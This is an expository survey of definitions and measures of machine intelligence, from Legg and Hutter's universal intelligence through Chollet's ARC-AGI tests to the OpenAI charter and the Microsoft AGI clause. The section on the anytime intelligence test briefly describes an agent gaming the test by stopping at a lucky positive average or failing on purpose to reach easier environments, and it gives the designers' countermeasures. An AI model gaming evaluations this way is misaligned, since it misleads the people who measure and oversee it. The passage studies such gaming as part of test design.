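No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object, so nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly. Even if a program could, an exact calculation would also require testing the agent in infinitely many environments.

Legg and Hutter answer with a comparison to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, but nobody can check for every possible regularity, so statisticians run a limited set of tests. If passing those tests defined randomness, someone could construct a sequence that had an obvious pattern but still counted as random. Legg and Hutter conclude that it is better to define the concept cleanly and then look for better tests. This is a good defence of the formula as a definition, but it does not help an engineer compare two programs.

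### The score depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Kolmogorov complexity needs a reference machine, a fixed computer that can run any program. The choice of machine often matters little. To switch machines, you can put a translation program in front of the original program, so no object's complexity rises by more than the length of the translator, which is negligible for a very long string.

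The choice of reference machine can change which agent has the higher universal intelligence, because most of the weight lies on environments with very short programs. If another reference machine swaps the complexities of environments 1 and 2 in the example, A scores 1/32 × 1, or about 0.03, and B scores 1/32 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/256 × 1, or about 0.27. This reverses their order, although neither agent has changed.

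Legg and Hutter knew that the order could change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the effect can be large by proving that even AIXI can score close to zero. They take AIXI's first action and design an environment in which that action leads to no reward for ever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment, say, 99 per cent of the weight. AIXI scores at most 0.01, and an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

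The same trick can also raise an agent's score. If nearly all the weight goes to an environment that cuts off the rewards of any agent that departs from a certain policy, that policy will score close to the maximum, even if the policy is to do nothing at all. Leike and Hutter call the score "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say which machines are natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they could simulate one another, and proved that this method produces no stable ranking. Another idea is to require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. A convention can fix part of the scale. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a symmetrical choice of weights that gives an agent acting at random a score of exactly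 1/2, but this does not determine how to rank two capable agents with different strengths, like A and B.

Even without bizarre machines, the measure would still weight simple environments heavily. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. One advantage of the unequal weights is that the "no free lunch" theorems don't apply to the measure. Those theorems show that no method beats any other on average across all problems when every problem counts equally. Some critics took them to mean that universal intelligence is impossible.

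### Goals as rewards

Legg and Hutter's model places the reward in the environment because an agent that controlled its own reward would do best by constantly giving itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. This placement seems odd, since the pain of touching a hot stove comes from the person's own body. They accept that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent, and say they merged the goal system with the environment for simplicity.

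That deals with where the reward comes from, but not with who chooses the goal. Sternberg's definition, one of their ten, describes intelligence as skill in achieving "whatever it is you want to attain", which may be good grades for one person and playing basketball for another. The formula instead measures how well an agent pursues goals that each environment sets, so choosing sensible goals doesn't raise an agent's score.

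Rewards also make a low score harder to interpret. An animal that fails at a task may be unable to do it, or may not have worked out what the task is. Legg and Hutter mention this problem in animal research, and their own measure has it too.

### Limits on time and computing power

The formula ignores how much time and computing power an agent uses. A program that finds a good move by trying every possibility for a million years scores the same as one that finds it immediately. Other researchers consider limits on resources essential to defining intelligence. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, and François Chollet takes account of how much experience a system needs to learn a skill.

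Legg and Hutter reply that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They regard efficiency as important but separate from intelligence, and note that their measure does favour agents that learn quickly from little data.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe disagree in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010). They argue that ignoring time makes building an intelligent system look easier than it is, because exhaustive search would be good enough. The rat example supports separating ability from efficiency, but a tester can't wait a million years for an answer, so a usable test has to account for time somehow.

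### The anytime intelligence test

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe set out to build such a test. They found that they could not simply sample environments according to their weights and run the agent in each. The sixteen or so simplest environments would carry about 95 per cent of the weight, so the test would rarely include an interesting one. In many environments the reward is the same whatever the agent does. Others might take hours to respond. And because Legg and Hutter cap the total reward, most of it will typically arrive in the first few rounds, which favours hasty agents.

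Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore made several changes:

- They measure complexity by the length of the program plus the logarithm of its longest response time. This rules out very slow environments and makes the measure computable.
- At every point in an environment, the agent's actions must still be able to affect its reward.
- Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average 0.
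- The score is the average reward, not the total.

The test adapts to the agent because the tester may not know how intelligent the agent is, or whether it reacts in microseconds or minutes. It starts with an environment of the lowest complexity and gives the agent one microsecond. After each environment, the time limit grows by half, and the complexity level is multiplied by one plus half the agent's average reward in that environment. An agent at level 10 that averages 0.6 moves up to level 13, and one that averages −0.4 drops to level 8. The agent never sees the same environment twice. Its final score is its average reward over all the environments, so the tester can stop at any time and have an estimate, which should improve as the test goes on. A person would have no time to act at first, but the limit reaches about one second after 34 environments, which take about two seconds altogether.

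Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also tried to prevent cheating. An agent might act at random until its average reward happens to be positive and then stop. They therefore count only the first part of its actions, in proportion to how much of the time had passed when it last acted. If it stops after eight actions, a quarter of the way through, only the first two count. An agent might also fail on purpose to get back to easier environments, but to drop far it would need strongly negative rewards, which would lower its score.

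The reference machine is still a free choice, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect that choice to matter less as the test gets longer and includes more complex environments.

### What happened when people and programs took the tests

Hernández-Orallo had already tried a simpler test on people. His C-test, from the late 1990s, consists of letter sequences with a calculated complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The harder sequence c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14, and the next letter is d. People's scores correlated strongly with their results on an IQ test, which suggested that one could build a sound intelligence test from mathematics alone. But in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe showed that a relatively simple program could do reasonably well on typical IQ questions. Because the C-test's questions are similar, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe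 concluded that it could not be universal. The C-test also did not require the examinee to plan or act.

The interactive test was meant to fix this. The anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* aimed eventually to measure apes, people and machines in the same way. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) ran the first trial, reported in *Comparing humans and AI agents*. They gave a version of the test to twenty students and staff from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard program that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation.

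The examinee moved around a network of three to nine cells. Two other characters, Good and Evil, moved through the same cells in a repeating pattern and left positive and negative rewards behind them. Nobody told the examinee which was which. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull would have revealed which character was Evil. Each examinee took 350 steps in total across seven networks.

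The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random play would average 0. Both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns, with a correlation between complexity and reward of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. The complexity measure therefore captured some of what makes an environment hard.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they took the result as a sign that the test was not general enough. The trial was also small, and it used a simplified version of the test that did not adapt to the examinee or take account of speed. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning in environments of this kind and kept a good one, while the people were new to the task. Still, if the test measured general intelligence well, one would expect twenty educated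 adults to clearly beat Q-learning's simple table of expected rewards.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspected that the main problem was weighting environments by simplicity, which Legg and Hutter had done to avoid favouring any species or culture. This weighting fills the test with short, repetitive patterns and almost never produces environments in which the agent has to build on earlier knowledge or deal with other intelligent agents. They proposed giving such environments more weight. Someone would then have to decide which environments matter, as in later proposals for a common scale.

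## Intelligence as learning and coping with new problems

Q-learning matched twenty adults in the trial of the anytime test, but the researchers had already tuned it for similar environments. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't account for this preparation. Other researchers think a definition of intelligence should, because with enough preparation a developer can make a system good at a task without making it intelligent. They look at how well a system copes with problems that nobody has prepared it for.

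### Chollet: how efficiently a system acquires skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then an AI researcher at Google, points out that a person who plays chess well must have learned to, and whatever made that possible will probably help them learn other things too. A chess program may owe its skill entirely to its programmers, in which case its victories are evidence of the programmers' intelligence. Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. A high score by itself therefore shows little about a system's intelligence.

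Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", and allows for three things when measuring it: priors, experience and generalization difficulty.

- The scope is the set of tasks that count, weighted by how much each one matters. If the aim is to measure human-like intelligence, tasks that don't matter to people get no weight.
- Priors are the relevant information that a system has before it starts to practise.
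- Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives while practising.
- Generalization difficulty is how far a solution that works on new cases has to differ from the simplest one that works on the practice cases.

To illustrate generalization difficulty, suppose a program must label points on a line as true or false. During training, it learns that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the simplest rules that fit these points is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one would label −0.1 correctly. Legg and Hutter's weighting favours agents that expect simple patterns, but Chollet thinks that preparing for an uncertain future takes more than the simplest rule that fitted the past.

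Chollet uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure all these quantities, and expresses each as a fraction of the length of the shortest program that solves new cases well enough. Suppose that for some kind of puzzle this program is 1,000 bits long.

- If you could build on the untrained system, you would still have to write 900 bits. The system's priors are therefore 0.1.
- If you could also build on the simplest program that fits the practice puzzles, you would still have to write 600 bits. The generalization difficulty is 0.6.
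- If each practice puzzle offers 50 bits of relevant information that the system doesn't yet have, each adds 0.05 to its experience.

Each task then contributes this amount to the system's intelligence:

value of the task × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over all the tasks in the scope and over the courses of practice the system might go through. A course of practice that doesn't lead to the required skill counts as zero, so a system that learns a task only some of the time gets a lower score.

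Now suppose that two systems both end up solving 90 per cent of new puzzles, but one needed 10 practice puzzles and the other needed 10,000, because it absorbed so little from each. If the task has a value of 1, they score:

- 10 puzzles: 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.9
- 10,000 puzzles: 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.1 + 500) = about 0.001

An ordinary exam would rate the two systems as equal. If the fast learner were also given the other 9,990 puzzles, its intelligence score would not change, because they would contain nothing new to it. A third system whose programmer had built in the whole solution would score zero, because it would not need to generalize.

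Like universal intelligence, the measure cannot be calculated exactly, and Chollet concedes that quantifying everything a system knows beforehand would generally be impractical. He therefore recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, to see which needs less experience to reach a fixed level of skill. The measure also requires someone to choose a scope of tasks, and Chollet openly chooses tasks that matter to people. He presents the definition as useful for AI research rather than as the only correct one.

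### Wang: adapting without enough knowledge or time

Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, also distinguishes intelligence from skill, but puts more emphasis on the conditions in which a system works. His paper *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as an information-processing system's ability to adapt to its surroundings "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

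"Insufficient" here means three things. The system has limited speed and memory, which it has to manage. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and an answer may come too late to be useful. It is also open to tasks and information of any content, including information that conflicts with its beliefs. A delivery driver who finds a road closed is in this position if the parcels are due by noon, there is no time to consider every alternative, and a customer may ring with an unforeseen request. A program that finds the shortest route by checking every route on a fixed map has all the knowledge and time it needs, so Wang would say it doesn't need intelligence.

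Wang defines adaptation as a system using its own past experience to deal with future situations. This has to happen within one system's lifetime, which rules out the evolution of a species. Wang judges the attempt rather than the result, because a sensible adjustment can make things worse if the future differs from the past. Under this definition, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as instinct in an animal or ordinary computation in a machine. A fixed ability is often better, because it is simpler and more efficient when the environment hardly changes.

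Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, turns this into a rough measure. Skill is a system's score at one moment, and intelligence is how fast that score changes with experience. If one program always scores 90 on a test and another improves from 20 to 60 in a week, the first is more skilled and the second is more intelligent. Among people, skill is a fair guide to how fast someone learns because everyone starts from a similar point. Computer programs can start anywhere, so a program's score is not a reliable guide to how fast it learns.

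On this measure, a typical machine-learning program loses its intelligence when its training ends, because its ability then stays roughly constant. An example would be a language model that a company releases and does not change afterward, except for what it learns within a conversation.

### Gignac and Szodorai: achieving novel goals

The psychologists Gignac and Szodorai wanted definitions of human and machine intelligence that matched as closely as possible. They gave each kind of intelligence an abstract definition, which explains the concept, and an operational one, which specifies how to measure it.

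| | People | Artificial systems |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using perceptual-cognitive processes | Maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using computational algorithms |
| Operational | Maximal capacity to complete a novel standardized task with veridical scoring using perceptual-cognitive processes | The same, but using computational algorithms |

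"Maximal" means that the definition concerns the best someone can do, not what they usually do. Some people do very well on tests but seldom use that ability in daily life, and the correlation between intelligence and how much people typically engage in intellectual activity is only about 0.45. "Novel" means that the person or system has had no exposure to the task and ideally doesn't know what type of question to expect. "Veridical scoring" means that answers are judged right or wrong by objective criteria on which experts widely agree.

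Gignac and Szodorai object that Chollet reduces intelligence to learning, which is only one of many abilities in models of human intelligence such as CHC theory. Their example is inspection time, the time a person needs to see two lines to tell which is longer (about 45 milliseconds for a typical healthy adult). The task requires no learning and almost no knowledge, yet people with shorter inspection times tend to do better on complex mental tests, with a correlation of about −0.5.

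This objection is only partly convincing, because Chollet uses "learning" more broadly than psychologists do. In CHC theory, learning efficiency covers tasks such as memorising which name goes with which face. Chollet's skill acquisition includes working out the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle from a few examples, which psychologists would call fluid reasoning. However, speed does not count directly in his formula, though many psychologists regard it as part of intelligence.

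Gignac and Szodorai also reject adaptation as the criterion. Skin adapts to sunlight by tanning, and birds adapt to the seasons by migrating, partly on instinct, but neither is a sign of cognitive ability. They add that it is often unclear whether an adaptation has succeeded. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, may be adaptive in general, but it often leads to poor decisions.

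These examples count against simple definitions such as Pintner's, but Wang's already excludes most of them. Skin does not use past experience to predict anything, and Wang treats instinct as the opposite of intelligence. Uncertainty about success also matters less under Wang's definition, which requires only the attempt. A drawback is that a system that constantly adjusts its behaviour but never achieves anything could still qualify as adaptive. Gignac and Szodorai's definition would exclude such a system because it requires achieving the goal.

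### Achievement, expertise and intelligence

Gignac and Szodorai distinguish intelligence from achievement, which is how well someone does in a subject after instruction or practice. A bar exam for lawyers is an achievement test, because the candidates have studied the material. Intelligence contributes to achievement, but the two share less than half of their variance. Expertise is exceptionally high performance that comes from long practice in one area.

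Their most striking example of expertise is two college students who practised remembering strings of digits. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. After about 250 hours of practice, the students could repeat 68 and 82, and one of them reached 106 after another 350 hours. Practice of this kind generally improves only the task that people practise, so these scores alone don't show that the students had extraordinary memories. In another study, training on digits did not improve people's memory for letters. People who practised with digits on a screen did no better with digits that they heard.

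The same thing happens on a smaller scale with intelligence tests. In one study, people took the Advanced Progressive Matrices, a set of 36 pattern puzzles, three times, about 45 days apart. They solved about two more puzzles each time. Other studies of the same test suggest that people become familiar with the format and refine their strategy, without getting better at reasoning. Publishers therefore restrict access to many intelligence tests.

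AI developers have often trained programs on the kinds of problems used to test them. Gignac and Szodorai cite a review of programs that solve pattern puzzles, which described the 60 puzzles in a standard human test as too few to train on. For a psychologist, any training on them would invalidate the result as a measure of intelligence. The training text of language models may also include test questions by accident. In 2024 Gignac and Szodorai concluded that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but that there was far less evidence of intelligence.

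That judgement was reasonable at the time, but there is now strong evidence against it from mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The conjecture says that in any network that stays connected if any single link is cut, one can choose a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. Mathematicians had failed for decades to prove it, so the model could not have found a finished proof in its training text. The goal was novel, and there are objective criteria for whether a proof is correct.

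Human mathematicians study for years before they prove anything new, and nobody thinks that makes their proofs mere recall, so the enormous amount of mathematics the model had studied is not enough reason to call its result expertise instead of intelligence. By Gignac and Szodorai's abstract definition, the model showed intelligence, at least in mathematics. Their operational definition is harder to apply, because an open problem is not a standardized task that many systems attempt under the same conditions.

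Chollet's and Wang's definitions leave more room for doubt. Under Chollet's, the judgment depends on how much relevant information the model had taken in before it found the proof, and a model trained on much of the mathematical literature might still learn inefficiently. Wang's definition would require knowing whether working on the proof made the model better at the next problem. The same model also did badly at first on a set of simple-looking puzzle games from a series of tests based on Chollet's definition.

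### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published the first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, together with his definition. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one task, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has to draw the grid that the rule would produce from it, including choosing its size.

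Chollet gave every task its own rule and kept some of the tasks secret so that memorised answers would not help. He also wanted to exclude acquired knowledge, so the tasks involve no language or facts about the world. They involve only what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and shapes that people have innately or develop very early. Two people who tried the secret tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent.

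AI systems scored much lower. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20 per cent, and the record had reached only about 34 per cent by early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in the meantime. Scores rose quickly when developers let systems adapt to each task during the test, by reasoning at length, searching for a suitable program or training further on the task's examples. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88 per cent, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per task.

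By then the test had shown serious weaknesses, which Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe in *ARC-AGI-2*. Together, the entrants of 2020 had solved 49 per cent of the secret tasks, mostly by brute-force search through many possible programs. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that most of the tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning, which helps to explain why search worked. The organisers had also used the same 100 secret tasks in four competitions and given out roughly 10,000 scores, so entrants could gradually tune their programs to those tasks.

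ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made brute-force search less useful by combining several rules in one task. In one example, the test-taker must cut out a framed area, resize the coloured shapes, and put each into its matching hole. A public version of o3 that scored 53 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 scored 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

This drop suggests that o3's earlier score had overstated its ability to handle unfamiliar puzzles. But the new tasks were also harder for people. Chollet and colleagues call all the tasks solvable by humans because at least two people solved each one, but overall people succeeded on only 66 per cent of the test grids they attempted.

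AI systems caught up on ARC-AGI-2 within two years. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24 per cent. In December 2026 four teams passed 85 per cent, and the winner reached 91.25 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaced the grid puzzles with short games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player isn't told the controls, the rules or how to win, and has to experiment to work out the goal and then reach it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

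The score depends on how many actions the player takes, so that trying everything gets little credit. For each level, it is:

(actions in the human baseline / actions the AI took)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level on their first attempt. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25 per cent and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. An AI can earn a little extra for beating the baseline, but this is capped so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the total. Later levels count for more.

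At launch, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans scored 100 per cent, while the leading AI models all scored below 1 per cent. The human figure again means that some people could solve each game, not that a typical person could. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two completed every level.

Part of the gap came from the test's setup. A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory and tools. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after each move. OpenAI tripled the model's score with a harness that kept this reasoning and condensed long histories. With the new harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. By the end of 2026 the best entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition had scored 72.56 per cent, and OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra had come close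 to a perfect score with one harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Whether a problem is really new

Applying any of the three definitions requires knowing what a system has encountered before. A psychologist can usually ask people whether they have taken a test. A language model has trained on a large part of all public text, and outsiders rarely know exactly what its training data included.

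The ARC tests show how hard it is to control for prior training. In the test files, numbers stand for colours, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model the numbers without mentioning colours or the name of the test. The model still used the correct colours in its reasoning, which strongly suggests that it had trained on ARC material. That material need not have included the secret puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The secret puzzles may then closely resemble many that the model has seen, even though it has never seen the secret ones themselves. Chollet's definition was meant to discount skill gained through this kind of training.

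The foundation mainly responds by making the secret tasks different in kind from the public ones. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 secret ones, and the two sets use largely different mechanics. To check that two games differ enough, the designers compare programs that solve them. If one program can solve both games and is less than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games are too similar. This check applies the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity, and is one of the few places where the mathematics of Chollet's definition affects how someone builds a test.

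The foundation also tries to exclude developers' help from its official scores. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness for a few of the public games. The model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game with the harness and zero without it. On another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. The high score therefore reflects the researchers' preparation more than the model's ability to cope with new games. But OpenAI's result shows that a harness can also remove an artificial handicap, so it isn't always obvious which help to exclude.

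An AI that finishes a new game in fewer moves than most people has clearly learned quickly within that game. In Chollet's terms, counting moves measures experience during the test but not priors. It also leaves out any reasoning the model does between moves, however long that takes.

Open mathematical problems have no known answers that could have leaked into a model's training data. That data may still include every method the proof requires, so the novelty may lie only in how the model combines them, as it does in many human discoveries.

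People also come to these tests with experience. The adults who played the ARC-AGI-3 games had spent years handling objects, and many had probably played video games, although the designers tried to make the games unlike existing ones. Nobody expects a person to start from nothing, so it would be unfair to require that of a machine. Gignac and Szodorai's definition allows for prior experience as long as the task is new. Chollet's formula requires a figure for how much the person and the machine each knew at the start. Without that figure, a test can show that a machine solved a new problem in fewer moves than a person, but not that it made better use of what it knew.

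## Engineering and industry definitions based on useful performance

Many engineers want to define intelligence by useful performance, much as a buyer would specify a machine. A warehouse that wants a robot to sort parcels can require 600 parcels an hour with at most one mistake in a thousand, then time the robot and count the mistakes. The buyer seldom needs to know how much knowledge a machine started with. The robot may have learned the job in a day or a year, or a programmer may have written every rule by hand. On this view, the difference between skill and intelligence, which is important to Chollet and Wang, matters less than whether the work gets done.

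### Albus and the NIST workshops

James Albus built robot control systems at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (1991), he defined intelligence as a system's ability to "act appropriately in an uncertain environment". An action is appropriate if it makes success more likely, and success means achieving subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal. If a delivery robot takes a route that is clear nine times out of ten, it has acted appropriately even if a lorry blocks the way that day.

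The goal and the criteria of success come from outside the system. A machine's designers, programmers and operators usually set them, while Albus considered an animal's ultimate goal to be spreading its genes. An engineer can therefore write down the goal before building a machine and test the finished machine against it. Legg and Hutter later used a similar idea, but they averaged performance over every environment a computer could simulate, whereas an engineer using Albus's definition only has to consider the environment where the machine will work.

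Albus wanted the definition to cover everything from a thermostat to the most sophisticated possible computer, and from an insect to Einstein. He included a robot that spot-welds car bodies, even though its engineers can explain every movement, because he refused to reserve the word "intelligence" for behaviour that nobody understands. He thought learning makes a system more intelligent but isn't required, since many creatures behave intelligently by instinct alone. Wang, however, regards instinct as the opposite of intelligence.

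If even a thermostat qualifies as intelligent, it is more useful to ask how intelligent a system is. Albus thought this depended on the system's computing power, the quality of its algorithms, and the information and values in its memory. He also described a design with several levels of control, each planning about ten times further ahead than the one below. Engineers can use this account to decide what to improve, but Albus gave no formula for ranking two finished machines.

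NIST began a series of workshops on measurement in 2000. According to NIST's *2000 Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS'00) Workshop*, participants were to discuss how to measure performance, evaluate intelligence, and relate the two. Evans and Messina, in *Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems*, told them that without measurements, sponsors could not judge whether research met their requirements and might pay for work that someone had already done. Buyers had no impartial test reports like those in *Consumer Reports*.

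Evans and Messina saw that measuring performance would not be simple either. A rescue robot may cross a pile of rubble because of its mechanical parts more than its software. A standard test course makes results repeatable, but developers may be tempted to build robots that are good at that course and little else. They concluded that no single intelligence test would be enough, and advised against spending too much time on measures modelled on human intelligence. Madhavan and Messina report in *Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS) 2006 Workshop* that by 2006 the workshop was concentrating on practical problems in industry, homeland security and the military.

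### Nilsson's employment test

Tests for individual jobs suit buyers, but they don't show how close machines are to doing everything that people can do. In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed combining them into an "employment test". Under this test, a machine has human-level intelligence if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and researchers can measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. The Foresight Institute, a technology research organisation, reproduces his sample of 22 jobs, which includes computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counsellor.

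The test covers jobs as varied as paralegal, dishwasher and counsellor, so a single trick is much less likely to work for it than for chess. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalls that in 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. They added that there might be a trick to chess, as different from human thinking as a wheel is from a leg. Deep Blue's brute-force search turned out to be such a trick.

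The fraction depends on how the list divides up the work. Suppose machines can do only three of the 22 jobs: programmer, paralegal and proofreader. They score 3/22, or 14 per cent. If the list split "programmer" into ten jobs, the same machines would score 12/31, or 39 per cent. Weighting each job by the number of people who do it would solve this problem.

Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, and replied that humans do all of those things. But no individual could do every job on the list, and MIRI conceded that this was a bit unfair to machines. It also argued, however, that many unusually skilled people could qualify for nearly all the jobs if they had a lifetime to train for each. It suggested giving machines a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. This would make the employment test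 easier to run, but exams cover only part of most jobs.

### OpenAI's charter, phrase by phrase

OpenAI put a similar idea into its charter in 2018, where it defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Almost every phrase leaves something open:

- "Highly autonomous" rules out a program that needs a person to direct each step, but the charter sets no limit on supervision.
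- "Systems" is plural, so thousands of narrow programs might qualify together even if none of them is general.
- "Outperform humans" could mean doing better than a typical worker or better than the best expert. It could also refer to quality, speed or cost.
- "Most" could mean more than half of all tasks, working hours or wages.
- "Economically valuable work" includes physical jobs such as roofing. It presumably leaves out unpaid work, so looking after children would count in a nursery but not at home.

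Any figure for how much work AI can do depends on the quality required, sometimes heavily. In an MIT study of AI models doing job tasks, reported by Fortune (2026), the models' chance of success never rose above 50 per cent when graders required "superior" work, whatever the length of the task. Companies have released better models since then.

Whether a system meets OpenAI's definition also depends on how "most" is measured. Suppose office work accounts for 40 per cent of all working hours and 55 per cent of all wages. Machines that outperform people at office work and nothing else would meet the definition if "most" is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours.

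The charter's wording is adequate as a mission statement because it gives staff and investors a rough idea of what the company wants to build. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define the term.

### High-level machine intelligence

Surveys of AI researchers often ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives two definitions of HLMI. In one, machines can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In the other, they outperform humans at every task. The second is much stricter, since a machine could meet the first while being incompetent at nearly half of all professions.

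In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". A machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job, so the wording probably accounts for much of the 69-year gap. The forecasts are now too old to be a good guide.

Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it changes society. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster, but there may still be a delay. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

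### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

Ambiguity is a bigger problem when money depends on the definition. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and got the right to sell products based on its technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that, under their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI could therefore gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft could gain from disputing it, and the charter's definition would not have settled the dispute.

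In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the test in OpenAI's charter, so the systems would also have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

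The profit test was a reasonable commercial term. Microsoft was one of those early investors, and the test protected its access to the technology until OpenAI could pay Microsoft what it was due. Profits are also easier to estimate than the share of all human work that a machine does better than people.

Profit may be a reliable measure, but it has little validity as a measure of intelligence because it also depends on the market. Suppose a company earns $120 billion a year by making a profit of $20 a month on each of 500 million subscribers. If a rival then launches an equally good model and competition cuts the profit to $2 a month, the company earns $12 billion a year from the same model. A developer that gives away an even better model might earn nothing.

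One argument for the profit test is that it is harder to cheat than a benchmark. A model can memorise the answers to an exam, but customers will probably stop paying if it doesn't do useful work. This is a good reason to treat revenue as evidence that a system is useful, but it doesn't make $100 billion a meaningful threshold for general intelligence, since a very profitable system could be narrow.

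In October 2025 the companies turned to expert judgement. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Much still depended on the panel's decision:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI.
- The companies would share revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

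Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on the panel. These rights would run until 2032 and cover models that OpenAI developed after AGI. The announcement did not give the panel's criteria. In February 2026 the companies said the contract's definition of AGI had not changed.

Two months later they replaced these conditions with dates and a cap on payments. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same. Musser reports that OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived. By then, none of the published payment terms depended on whether it had.

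### Levels of AGI

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to replace the single threshold with a scale. Their 2023 paper *Levels of AGI* sorts systems by how well they do their tasks (performance) and how wide a range of tasks they can do (generality). A system can rate high on one and low on the other. Musser gives the example of pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

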